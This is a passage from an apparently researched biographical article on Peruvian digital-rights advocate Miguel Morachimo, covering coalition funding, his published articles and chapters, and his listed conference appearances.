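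The only funding details cover the period after Morachimo was director. The Mott Foundation's *Al Sur Coalition* records a $200,000 grant from July 2023 to June 2025, which the Chilean group Derechos Digitales held on the coalition's behalf.

Seven of the nine groups behind the 2019 submission, including Hiperderecho, also produced national editions of *¿Quién defiende tus datos?*. The regional network was fairly small, and its members already knew one another's work.

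### His own articles and conference appearances

Morachimo's article about thepiratebay.pe appeared in January 2014 in Digital Rights LAC, a bulletin on digital rights in Latin America and the Caribbean. The editors had asked specialists around the region to assess the previous year. In their question to Morachimo, they assumed that the cancellation of the domain showed bad legislation and a poor understanding of the internet. Amalia Toledo translated the article for the English edition.

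He also wrote a chapter on the conflict between transparency and data protection in Peru for a 2018 book on Latin American digital rights, published by the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio. His later article with Villena on officials' e-mails covers a version of this conflict.

The Necessary and Proportionate campaign, which promotes principles for applying human rights law to government surveillance of communications, lists Morachimo among the authors on its website. The listing includes no article titles or links, so it does not show what he wrote for the campaign or whether he helped draft the principles.

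Open AIR listed Morachimo as a speaker in 2013, but his profile there does not include a talk topic. MyData, whose conferences are about giving people more control over their personal data, included him in a 90-minute online session in December 2020 called "MyData Operators – a view from LatAm". MyData uses "operator" to mean a service that helps people manage who can use their data. His MyData profile does not describe what he argued.
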